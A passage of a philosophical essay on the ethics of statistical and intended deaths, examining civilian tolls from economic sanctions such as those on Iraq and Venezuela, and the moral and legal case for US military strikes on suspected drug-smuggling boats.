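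Much of the puzzle about the thousand strikes disappears if we separate the pilot's decision from the general's. The pilot who attacks one truck imposes a 2 percent risk of killing a civilian, and has to justify only that. The general who orders the whole campaign is choosing about twenty deaths, just as the government that licenses the fuel additive is choosing ten. He can't excuse them by saying that the risk from each strike was small. An absolutist can allow the campaign because the general need not aim at anyone's death, but the general still needs a reason strong enough to justify about twenty deaths.

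The general, unlike the pilots, can also tell when the estimates are wrong. If sixty civilians die instead of the expected twenty, bad luck is not a believable explanation. Gillard suggests that repeated high civilian losses may call into question whether the attacker is taking the precautions that Article 57 requires. A general who sees the sixty deaths and lets his staff keep estimating 2 percent is no longer taking those precautions.

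## Are deaths from economic sanctions a side effect or a means of coercion?

Economic sanctions are the deliberate withdrawal of normal trade or financial relations in response to a target's political behavior, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions*. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025) describes how sanctions can kill by leaving the government less money for clinics and the country less foreign currency for food and medicine, and by making it hard for aid agencies to operate. The victims die of ordinary diseases, and even afterward nobody can say which of them would have lived without the sanctions. Officials who impose sanctions, unlike a general who orders air strikes, therefore can't check their estimates by counting the dead. Researchers can only compare the number of deaths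 with an estimate of how many there would have been anyway.

In 2010–22 a quarter of all countries were under American, European or United Nations sanctions, compared with 8 percent in the 1960s. Woodrow Wilson recommended sanctions as a "peaceful, silent, deadly remedy", as the philosopher Joy Gordon notes in *Economic Sanctions, Just War Doctrine* (1999), and many people still consider them gentler than bombing. Whether they are easier to justify than bombing depends on how many people they kill and whether they are meant to work by making people suffer.

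### The child deaths in Iraq

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The sanctions stayed in place after the 1991 war because the Council would not lift them until Iraq destroyed its weapons of mass destruction. Before the sanctions, Iraq imported about 70 percent of its food. Several surveys seemed to show that Iraqi children were dying at a very high rate. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, trace how views of those findings changed.

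| Survey | Earlier deaths under five, per 1,000 births | Later deaths under five, per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|
| International Study Team, 1991 | 43 (1986–90) | 128 (January to August 1991, including the war) |
| UN food agency, Baghdad only, 1995 | 33 (before sanctions) | 245 (under sanctions) |
| Unicef, central and southern Iraq, 1999 | 56 (1984–89) | 131 (1994–99) |
| Three national surveys of 2004, 2006 and 2011 | Slightly below the rate for 1991 | About 40 (1995–2000) |

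The 1995 survey in Iraq led two researchers to suggest that sanctions had killed 567,000 children. Saddam Hussein's government had supplied the survey's field staff. When teams with foreign supervisors reinterviewed the same women in 1996 and 1997, they could not confirm many of the deaths and found that interviewers had recorded some miscarriages and stillbirths as dead children, but few people noticed the correction.

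Unicef's survey looked much better. It covered 24,000 households in the center and south, and an independent panel found no fault with it, but the government had again provided the interviewers there. Unicef's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died in 1991–98 if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. That number soon became the standard figure for children killed by sanctions, although it also included deaths from the war and its aftermath. Opponents of the 2003 invasion cited the survey to warn what another war might do, and in 2010 Tony Blair cited its death rate to show how much good the invasion had done.

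The three surveys after 2003 found no large, lasting rise in child deaths. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Saddam's government rigged the Unicef results, during either the interviews or the data entry, to get the sanctions lifted. The UN changed its own estimates in 2009 without publicity. Many writers on the ethics of sanctions still use the old figure, as does the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

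The advocacy group GICJ rejects this revision in *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime* and recalls that Iraqis held funerals for children almost daily. They surely did, but there would have been daily funerals under either account. Blair said that a rate of 130 per 1,000 meant about 90,000 deaths a year, which implies about 690,000 births a year. With that many births, even a rate of 40 per 1,000 would mean that about 75 young children died every day.

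The episode also shows that a confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for a government that tampers with the answers. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* reports that in 2003 one group of researchers was 95 percent certain that the war and sanctions had killed between 380,000 and 480,000 children in 1991–98, while another put excess child deaths for 1991–96 at no more than 68,000.

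Sanctions may still have killed people, because a steady death rate can hide deaths if the rate would otherwise have fallen. If, for illustration, sanctions kept Iraq's rate ten points higher than it would have been, about 7,000 more children died each year, or nearly 90,000 by 2003. But Iraq had begun to fall behind its neighbors in the early 1980s, during its war with Iran, so it is hard to say how much of the gap sanctions caused. Dyson and Cetorelli think sanctions were a very small part of the troubles that Saddam brought on his country.

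### Half a million deaths a year?

Rodríguez and colleagues compared death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. Their basic method measures how each country's mortality changed when sanctions began or ended, after removing changes common to all countries in the same year. It adjusts for income, girls' schooling, democracy, war and a few other conditions, and gives more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones.

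They found that sanctions raised mortality by about 9 percent among children under five (95 percent confidence interval, 4 to 14 percent) and by about 2 percent among people aged 60 to 80. They also estimated the deaths from unilateral sanctions, which the United States or the European Union imposes without UN sanctions on the same target. These came to 564,258 a year in 2012–21 (interval, 367,838 to 760,677), about five times the number of battle deaths. Children under five made up about half of all the deaths the researchers attributed to sanctions since 1970.

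Economic sanctions raised infant mortality by about 6 percent in the first three years and by more than 10 percent after seven. The researchers checked in several ways whether more people would have died anyway because the countries were already in crisis. Death rates in the target countries were not significantly higher just before the sanctions, and they rose the longer the sanctions lasted.

Another check used votes in the UN General Assembly. Western governments are more likely to sanction a country that votes differently from them, and a country's votes should not directly affect its babies' health, so any extra deaths associated with voting differences probably come from the sanctions. By this stricter test, unilateral sanctions significantly raised mortality only among newborns and infants. The evidence for these deaths is therefore stronger than the evidence for the total of 564,258,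 which comes from applying the basic method to every age group.

Cuts in aid, which Rodríguez and colleagues did not count as sanctions, also appear to raise mortality. According to Think Global Health, *The impact of aid sanctions on maternal and child mortality, 1990–2019* (Gibson, Wise and colleagues, 2025) found that 88 such cuts raised infant mortality by an average of 3.1 percent and maternal mortality by 6.4 percent.

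Other results fit less well. Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond national resilience*, accept the general finding but point out that an earlier study found UN sanctions deadlier than American ones. Rodríguez and colleagues found no significant effect of UN sanctions, though they warn that their data can't rule out a large one. One of the four critics, Majdzadeh (2026), adds in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm* that Iran has lived under some of the world's heaviest sanctions without a clear break in its life expectancy trend. He suspects that families and the health system absorbed much of the harm, since research on Iran found repeated trouble with the supply and cost of medicines. If he is right, which is plausible, an average across 152 countries is a poor guide to any one of them.

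Economists disagree most sharply about Venezuela. Weisbrot and Jeffrey Sachs estimated that sanctions had caused 40,000 deaths there, but Brookings' *Revisiting the evidence* found that their method could not show that sanctions were the cause. Santos, Morales-Arilla and Partipilo Cornielles (2026) argued that the economy would have shrunk even faster without sanctions. Rodríguez (2026), in *On the implausibility of the benign sanctions hypothesis*, replied that their projections imply a 98 percent fall in output, to $107 a person, which no economy has ever suffered. This is a strong objection to their projections, but it doesn't establish how many deaths the sanctions caused. Rodríguez has a stake in the dispute, because he directs the non-profit Oil for Venezuela and has testified as an expert in lawsuits involving the country.

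The political scientist John Mearsheimer has said that American sanctions "murdered" around 38 million people between 1971 and 2021. Oberg (2026), in *What Mearsheimer Gets Right — and Wrong — About 38 Million Sanctions Deaths*, objects that the study behind this figure covered European sanctions too. The word "murdered" is a bigger problem than the number, because whether the deaths were murders depends on what the sanctions were for, and even a perfect estimate of the deaths would not show that.

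### Hardship as a means

Sanctions can work in two main ways. Some deny the target something it needs for its policy. Governments froze Libya's state funds in 2011, for example, to stop Muammar Gaddafi from paying mercenaries. Others put pressure on a whole population, in the hope that people will turn against their government or that the government will give in to spare them. The test that separated the two bombers also separates these. The freeze would still have kept money from the mercenaries if every Libyan had stayed as well off as before, whereas sanctions meant to cause unrest fail if they leave everybody comfortable.

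| Measure | What the plan needs | Civilian hardship | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing a ruler's accounts or banning arms sales | He can't pay for weapons or soldiers | Side effect | Side effect |
| Banning minerals from mines that guerrillas control | The guerrillas lose income | Side effect | Side effect |
| Damaging an economy until the public protests | People are worse off | Means | Foreseen result of the means |
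| Starving a city until its leaders can't bear to watch | People visibly die | Means | Means |

Measures of the first two kinds can still kill. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems*, a 2023 review, describes research on American sanctions against guerrilla-controlled mining in Congo. The sanctions apparently raised infant mortality because families near the mines lost their incomes. Those deaths were a side effect, so the doctrine of double effect permits them only if weakening the guerrillas was a good enough reason to accept them.

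Gordon argues that the doctrine cannot excuse sanctions against a whole economy, because the damage to civilians is "necessary and instrumental". She points out that critics who say sanctions "didn't work" often mean that they didn't disrupt the economy enough. Rodríguez and colleagues note that some American policymakers have acknowledged that sanctions are meant to work partly by worsening living conditions. In a report on Cuba, CEPR, the think tank that funded their study, argues that American measures since 2017 appear intended to cause recessions and inflation. *US Sanctions and the Sharp Rise in Infant Mortality in Cuba* (Main, Sammut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cuban infant mortality rose from 4.0 to 9.9 per 1,000 births between 2018 and 2025. The pandemic fell within that period, though, and the rise alone doesn't show how much of it was due to sanctions.

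An essay from the Prindle Institute (2022) draws a parallel with Anscombe's charge against Truman over the atomic bombings, but the parallel is only partly right. An official who wants shortages does not need anyone to die of them, and hardship is less closely tied to death than an explosion is. An economy can shrink by a tenth without killing anybody, while a bomb kills most of the people it hits. Strikes and boycotts also hurt bystanders to put pressure on somebody else, and few people regard them as anything like killing.

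The poorer people are, the more likely economic hardship is to kill them. In Gordon's example, a family with savings will hardly notice the loss of $1,000, but a poor family may lose its heating for the winter. Similarly, tighter sanctions on a rich country deprive its citizens of luxuries, but in a country that already struggles to feed its children, the only hardship left to add may be hunger. An official who tightens sanctions on such a country may say that he intends only the hunger, not the deaths. Quinn or McMahan would answer that intending the hunger is enough to count against him, since he deliberately subjects people to something he knows is bad for them.

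### Sieges and blockades

Gordon sees sanctions as a bureaucratic form of siege. She relies on Walzer, who held that a besieging army expects to win through "the fearful spectacle of the civilian dead". A besieged city feeds its soldiers first, so the old, the sick and the very young die before them. Walzer thought a siege was permissible if the army let civilians leave.

Walzer also condemned the British naval blockade of Germany in the First World War, which stopped food as well as weapons. The British could say that they wanted to weaken the German army and did not need any civilians to die. But the army had first claim on food, so the blockade could hurt soldiers only after it had hurt civilians. Walzer thought the doctrine of double effect could not excuse the blockade, because the British could not spare civilians without giving up the plan.

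Civilian deaths are a serious problem for sanctions that seek to deny weapons by impoverishing a whole country, as the sanctions on Iraq partly did. The hardship is not strictly a means, since the policy doesn't depend on the public suffering. But a government under sanctions usually looks after its army and its own members first, and the officials who impose the sanctions know this. On Walzer's stricter version of double effect, they must also try to reduce the harm. In a siege they might do so by letting civilians leave, but a population of twenty million can't leave, so the nearest substitute is an exemption for food and medicine that works in practice. The Security Council began to arrange one for Iraq in 1995, but supplies did not improve much until 1998.

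### Compared with war, or with doing nothing

Drew Christiansen and Gerard Powers, whom Gordon answers at length, think this comparison with siege is mistaken because a siege is part of a war, whereas a government imposes peacetime sanctions to avoid one. They would permit a government to harm innocent people on purpose, but only by degrading their daily life for a time to protect other people's more basic rights, and only if the sanctions do not threaten the population's survival or seriously damage its health.

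This is the best defense of sanctions as a form of pressure, because it doesn't depend on calling the hardship a side effect. Critics can also test it, and if the estimates for infants are even roughly right, many actual sanctions break the rule. *More Ethical than Not (1999)*, a reply to Gordon, attributes such failures to careless design and not to sanctions as such. The weak results for UN sanctions, which in recent decades have mostly been designed to spare civilians, give this some support, but the earlier study that found them deadlier than American ones is evidence against it.

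Christiansen and Powers also suggest that a population may consent to sanctions or share responsibility for its government's policies. Many black South Africans did support the sanctions against apartheid, although they suffered from them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that hardly any population is unanimous, and that children are not responsible for what their government does. About half of the estimated deaths are of children under five, who can neither consent nor share responsibility, so these arguments cover at most part of the toll.

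A consequentialist would compare the deaths that sanctions cause with those they prevent. Suppose that sanctions on a country of 20 million people would last ten years and raise annual deaths by 0.02 percent of the population, the average that Rodríguez and colleagues estimated. They would kill about 40,000 people. Suppose also that their success would avert a war that would kill 200,000. The most extensive study of past cases found that sanctions helped to achieve their goal about a third of the time. At that rate, they would save an expected 67,000 lives, more than they would take. The political scientist Robert Pape thought that sanctions had clearly succeeded by themselves in only about 5 percent of cases. At his rate, they would save an expected 10,000 lives, far fewer than they would take.

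Some people argue that a state which stops trading with another merely declines to help it, just as a baker who refuses to serve a customer does not attack him. This seems right if the target can easily buy elsewhere. It is much less convincing when the state also forbids its own citizens to trade and uses the world's dependence on the dollar to frighten off foreign banks and suppliers. If the baker makes every other baker in town refuse as well, and the customer starves, he has done more than let the customer die.

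Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that, from a rights-based point of view, evidence that sanctions cost lives should be reason enough to suspend them. But the same principle would forbid the fuel additive and most roads. A believer in rights needs a further reason to object to sanctions, such as the size of the risk or the use of people's hardship as leverage.

### Victims whom nobody can identify

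In *Rethink sanctions. They're killing as many people as war does*, Weisbrot (2025) suspects that governments favor sanctions partly because the deaths they cause are less visible than deaths in war. If he is right, officials are giving less weight to unidentified victims.

One respectable reason for treating statistical deaths differently is that each person bears only a tiny risk, which may be worth taking for some benefit. Sanctions seldom meet either condition. An extra 0.02 percent risk of death a year is one in 5,000, about 200 times the risk from the additive, and the risk is higher for infants. The people who bear it get no direct benefit in return, such as cheaper heating. Some of them may gain if their government changes its policy, which is why South African support for sanctions mattered so much, but officials who impose sanctions without asking them can hardly claim to be acting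 in their interest.

The victims' anonymity does not change what officials who impose sanctions intend, just as it did not change what the Tylenol poisoner intended. If the officials want shortages in order to cause unrest, they would want them just as much if they had a list of the people who would die.

A commander who bombs a crowded house can be sure that people will die, while an official who signs a sanctions order can reasonably doubt the studies linking sanctions to deaths. That uncertainty justifies discounting the deaths by their probability, but not ignoring them. An official who gave the estimate by Rodríguez and colleagues a 50% chance of being right, and otherwise assumed no deaths, would still have to count about 280,000 expected deaths a year.

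## Can preventing overdose deaths justify killing suspected drug smugglers?

Officials who impose sanctions accept statistical deaths in the hope of changing what a government does. The United States, by contrast, intentionally kills particular people in its strikes on suspected drug boats, and defends the strikes by pointing to the overdose deaths it expects to prevent. The lottery had the same structure, but nobody claimed that the person whose name came up had done anything wrong. The Trump administration says that the people on the boats are terrorists who poison Americans, so its case depends partly on the number of deaths prevented and partly on whether the people killed are liable to be killed.

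### The strikes and the claimed war

The first strike, on September 2, 2025, killed eleven people on a speedboat in the Caribbean. The strike on November 30, 2026 was the 73rd that the military had disclosed, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). After another on December 5, the Associated Press had counted at least 248 deaths, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026). The Pentagon publishes no total, so journalists and researchers add up the strikes that officials announce on social media. Southern Command, which runs American military operations in most of Latin America, told the Defense Department's Inspector General that it could not release a full accounting.

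Isacson and Walsh (2026), in *Killing Spree*, a report for the human rights group WOLA, counted 221 deaths in 63 attacks up to July 14. Three other people survived and went home to countries where they face no charges. Of the dead, 25 had survived the first explosion. The military killed two of them with a second strike and never recovered the other 23.

In July 2025, President Trump authorized force against cartels that the government had designated as terrorist organizations, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the strikes on August 5. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions generally bind the executive branch, issued its memo on the strikes' legality on September 5, three days after the first strike. These dates come from *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), a ruling by the federal judge hearing a lawsuit for the memo's release. The lawsuit was ongoing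 in mid-November, according to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*. Members of Congress have read the memo, and one senator called it "broad enough to authorize just about anything".

The administration has told Congress that the United States is in a "non-international armed conflict" with the cartels, that the smugglers are "unlawful combatants", and that it is acting in self-defense. In an armed conflict, soldiers may kill enemy fighters who pose no immediate danger, whereas police may kill only to stop an imminent threat to life. *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026), a case report from the American Society of International Law, explains that a non-international armed conflict requires protracted violence between a government and an organized armed group. Selling drugs does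 great harm, but it isn't violence of that kind, and lawyers outside the administration have overwhelmingly rejected the claim of armed conflict.

The administration has also told Congress that the strikes are not "hostilities", which would need congressional approval after sixty days, because the boats cannot endanger American forces. Jacob Sullum, quoted in Reason (2026), replies that the administration has thereby conceded that the targets posed no immediate threat. That does not quite follow, since a sniper who is in no danger may still shoot a murderer to protect somebody else. But it is hard to see how boats that cannot endanger American forces are carrying out an armed attack on the United States.

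### Twenty-five thousand lives per boat

Trump made the argument from numbers most plainly on *60 Minutes*, where he said, "Every single boat that you see that's shot down kills 25,000" Americans (quoted in The Intercept, 2025). According to *208 Murders and Counting*, a newsletter by the commentator Wellborn, he has since said that the campaign has saved more than a million lives. Vice President Vance called killing cartel members "the highest and best use of our military".

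If each of the 73 strikes up to the end of November had saved 25,000 people, the total would be

73 × 25,000 = 1,825,000

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recorded about 108,000 American overdose deaths from all drugs in 2022, the worst year. At that rate, 1.8 million deaths would take almost seventeen years. Fewer than five boats would account for all the country's overdose deaths in a year.

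The figure also implies an impossible number of past deaths. The head of Southern Command told the Senate in 2025 that he could intercept only 10 to 20 percent of the trafficking he saw, so at least four boats got through for every one his forces stopped. Two retired officers quoted by Isacson and Walsh say American forces have stopped more than 1,000 boats. If the ratio was always about the same, at least 4,000 others got through, and at 25,000 deaths each they would have killed 100 million Americans. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) rightly called the claim "patently false".

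Another problem with the argument is that fentanyl, which causes most American overdose deaths, comes mainly over the land border from Mexico. The boats in the Caribbean mostly carry Colombian cocaine, much of it bound for Europe, according to the American Society of International Law's report. A consequentialist would count European lives as well, but Americans cannot claim to be defending themselves by saving Europeans. The objection about Europe is weaker for the Pacific, where Isacson and Walsh place 44 of the first 63 attacks, because the main cocaine route to the United States runs up that coast and through Mexico.

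Refuting the figure of 25,000 is not enough to condemn the strikes on consequentialist grounds, because they could save far fewer people and still save more than they kill. Each strike has killed about three or four people. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention linked cocaine to about 29,000 deaths in 2023, most of which also involved fentanyl. At that rate, there would be about 36,000 deaths in fifteen months, roughly the length of the campaign so far. If the strikes had prevented 0.7 percent of those deaths, they would have saved as many people as they killed. A moderate deontologist who counted each killing as heavily as 30 deaths would require the strikes to have prevented about a fifth of those deaths.

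There is little sign that the boat strikes have prevented any overdose deaths. The administration has claimed to have stopped 97 percent of cocaine shipments by sea, but Isacson and Walsh found no clear effect on American cocaine markets or on seizures at the border. Smugglers can still use container ships, overland routes or short trips along the coast. A fall in overdose deaths would not be good evidence that the strikes work, since deaths had already begun to fall in 2023. Even General Francis Donovan, who now leads Southern Command, told senators that strikes on boats were "probably not the most effective tool".

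In the lottery, officials knew that one death would prevent ten. Southern Command will not release the measures it uses to judge whether the operation is working, so the government is asking the public to accept deaths that are certain in exchange for a benefit the public cannot check.

### Could the Coast Guard have stopped the boats?

Suppose the figure were right, and three smugglers were about to land a cargo that would kill 25,000 people. If nothing else could stop them, a consequentialist would kill them, and so would the threshold deontologist whose ban on intentional killing gives way at 1,000 lives. Neither would need to ask whether the smugglers were liable, because on either view saving 25,000 people would justify killing three innocent people too. But if a patrol could stop the boat, killing the smugglers would save no additional lives.

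The United States had a well-tested way of stopping boats. A crew orders the boat to halt, fires warning shots, and then has a sharpshooter in a helicopter disable its engines. Officers seize the drugs as evidence and arrest the smugglers, who may become useful informants. The two retired officers say American forces stopped those 1,000 boats this way without deliberately killing anyone.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that interception "doesn't work", because the cartels expect to lose about 2 percent of their cargo and plan for it. "What will stop them is when you blow them up," he said the day after the first strike. If the 2 percent figure is right, interception has not done enough. But cartels could also plan for the loss of a few more boats and their crews, and their costs depend on how many boats they lose.

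Commanders had complained for years that they had too few ships and aircraft to intercept more boats. For the new operation, the administration sent about a tenth of the Navy's deployed fleet to the region, and the Inspector General estimated that the boat strikes cost about $647 million between September 2025 and March 2026. Some of those ships had other missions, such as the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Still, after spending that much on the strikes, the government cannot easily claim that it lacks the means to arrest smugglers.

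The best reply is that an armed drone can reach a boat when no patrol is nearby. This is probably true of some strikes, since eight people who jumped overboard in one attack waited almost two days before a rescue plane set out. In those cases the only options may have been to kill the crew or let the boat go. It is not known how common such cases are, because Southern Command refuses to explain how it chooses between a strike and an interception. If the authorities had let a boat go, they could still have tried to save lives by intervening with the importers, dealers or users the cocaine had yet to reach.

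### Are smugglers liable for overdose deaths?

Even an absolutist could accept the strikes if the people on the boats were liable to be killed. A person can be liable without holding a weapon. Someone who knowingly drives a hired killer to his victim's house may be liable if nothing else will prevent the murder, even though the murder still depends on the killer's choice. The later choices of sellers and users therefore don't by themselves rule out smugglers' liability.

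It matters, though, that an overdose death depends partly on the user's choice. The murder victim has agreed to nothing, while most cocaine users know they are taking a dangerous drug. Their choice is not always free or well informed, since some are addicted and some die because a dealer has mixed fentanyl into the cocaine without telling them. But in the fentanyl case, the smuggler may not have known that anyone would do this, and the dealer is much more responsible than he is.

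Defenders of the strikes reply that traffickers share responsibility for the harm. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification*, retired general Charles Dunlap argues that traffickers "want to create addicts" and so intend harm. A retired military lawyer adds that cartel leaders know some users will die.

The lawyer's point also applies to a government that licenses the fuel additive, since it too knows that some people will die. Only the trafficker seems to act wrongly, because the government has a decent reason and the trafficker has only profit. But wrongly imposing a risk does not usually make a person liable to be killed. The managers of the Breakout bus company kept bad brakes on their buses because crashes were good for business, and nobody would think it justified to kill them.

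Dunlap's point is better. A cartel needs addicts but gains nothing from dead customers, so it intends the addiction and only foresees the deaths. In McMahan's revision of Quinn's distinction between direct and indirect agency, intending an effect that is bad in itself for someone is enough to make the agency direct. This is a strong reason to condemn the people who run the trade, but a much weaker reason to kill a man they paid to steer a boat. Isacson and Walsh describe crew members who took the work for modest pay because they were desperate for money.

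The crew's contribution may be substantial. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a boat carries one three-hundredth of a year's supply of cocaine, that the whole supply leads to 30,000 deaths, and that nobody replaces a lost cargo. The boat would then account for 100 deaths, or about 30 for each member of a crew of three or four. Someone who thinks liability depends on expected harm might conclude that the crew are liable to be killed. But defensive killing must also help prevent the harm. If the cartel sends another boat, killing the crew prevents almost none of those deaths, however much they would have contributed to them.

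Killing suspected smugglers for what they have already done would be punishment, not defense. In Reason's *How murdering suspected drug dealers became the new normal* (2026), Sullum points out that American law does not impose the death penalty for smuggling cocaine. He adds that most of the dead would probably not even have been prosecuted if the Coast Guard had caught them, judging by what happened to smugglers arrested around the same time. The three survivors went home without charges, which supports his point and makes it hard to believe that the men were dangerous enough to kill.

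If a small contribution to overdose deaths is enough to make smugglers liable to be killed, then growers, money launderers, street dealers and perhaps the users whose money pays for the trade are liable too. A standard this low would also make many civilians liable in war.

### Is the target the cargo or the crew?

The secret legal memo apparently does not rely on overdose deaths. Officials familiar with it told The Intercept that it treats the drugs as the target, because cartels use the revenue to pay for their fighting, and the people on board as collateral damage. The administration has given at least three explanations of what the strikes are for, and the crew's deaths play a different role in each.

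| Purpose of the strike | What the plan needs | Crew's deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Deprive a cartel of revenue | The drugs sink | Side effect |
| Frighten other smugglers | Smugglers see that they may die | Means |
| Kill enemy fighters | The crew die or can no longer fight | Intended |

If the drugs are the only target, the attackers should be glad when the crew escape, but Trump's words suggest that killing the crew is also an aim. He said that the first strike should "serve as notice to anybody even thinking about bringing drugs" to America, and later that "we're just going to kill people that are bringing drugs into our country". Rubio's argument also depends on deterrence, since destroying the cargo alone would only add to the losses that he says the cartels can absorb.

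The second strike on September 2 is the clearest evidence that the killing was intentional. Lawmakers who watched the video described two men in distress, clinging to the wreckage, and Harrison (2026), in *The Boat Strikes Aren’t Part of a War. They’re Murder*, writes that the military answered their signals for help with another bomb. Someone who wanted only to destroy the drugs would have had no reason to strike again unless he thought there was still cocaine in the wreckage, and even then he could have rescued the men first.

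When American forces bombed the Islamic State's oil trucks in Syria in November 2015 to cut the group's revenue, they first dropped leaflets telling the drivers to run. A crew at sea cannot escape that way, but a patrol could take the men off the boat before sinking it, as the Coast Guard has often done.

Treating the deaths as collateral damage also removes the main public argument for the strikes, because fewer overdoses are not a military advantage and the law of war would not let an attacker count them. The attacker would have to show that the money a cartel lost with the cargo justified killing three or four people. The administration has another way to avoid that comparison. In a separate memo on the capture of Maduro, its lawyers wrote that civilians take a direct part in hostilities by "assisting in war-sustaining activities", and so may be killed. A critic at Just Security, a law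 and policy site, notes that the lawyers cited nothing in support. If the lawyers were right, an army could kill the farmers whose taxes pay for a war, as well as the workers who make the shells.

### How sure was the military of who was on board?

All these arguments assume that the people on the boats were smugglers. After each strike, Southern Command says "confirmed intelligence" showed the boat was trafficking drugs, but it gives no names and publishes no evidence. According to Engelmayer's ruling, Hegseth's order reportedly did not require the military to identify anyone on a boat before attacking it. Pentagon officials told Congress they only had to connect the people on board to a designated group, even if the link was "as much as three hops away from a known member". According to Defector's *The U.S. Is Still Killing People In Illegal Boat Strikes*, two senators have reportedly said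 that a boat doesn't even have to be carrying drugs if it is sailing a known trafficking route.

The doubts began with the first boat, which had eleven people on board. Most of the boats that the military has hit since then had no more than four, and smugglers have good reason not to risk eleven people on one cargo. In June 2026 The Intercept reported that a member of Congress or an aide had asked Rear Admiral Brian Bennett, at a classified briefing the previous autumn, whether any of the eleven could have been victims of human trafficking. "They could be," he replied, according to two people who were there. Techdirt's *Military Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Murdered Human Trafficking Victims* (2026), which quotes the exchange, says the strike "likely" killed more victims than criminals, but Bennett said only that some of the eleven could have been victims.

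The admission is still serious. If Bennett was right, the military fired without ruling out that some of the people on board were the smugglers' prisoners. Such prisoners would be innocent, and no theory of liability for drug deaths would apply to them. Admiral Frank Bradley, who ordered the second strike, maintains that the military had identified all eleven people, but several government sources told The Intercept that the military did not know all their names.

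A campaign of this size would kill many innocent people even if the intelligence were fairly reliable. If each of the 248 people killed had a 90 percent chance of being a smuggler, about 25 of them were probably not smugglers. An absolutist who allowed each strike would face the problem of the woman with a thousand doubtful targets. A criminal court hears the evidence before it punishes anyone, and at sea a boarding party can usually resolve the doubt by searching the boat.
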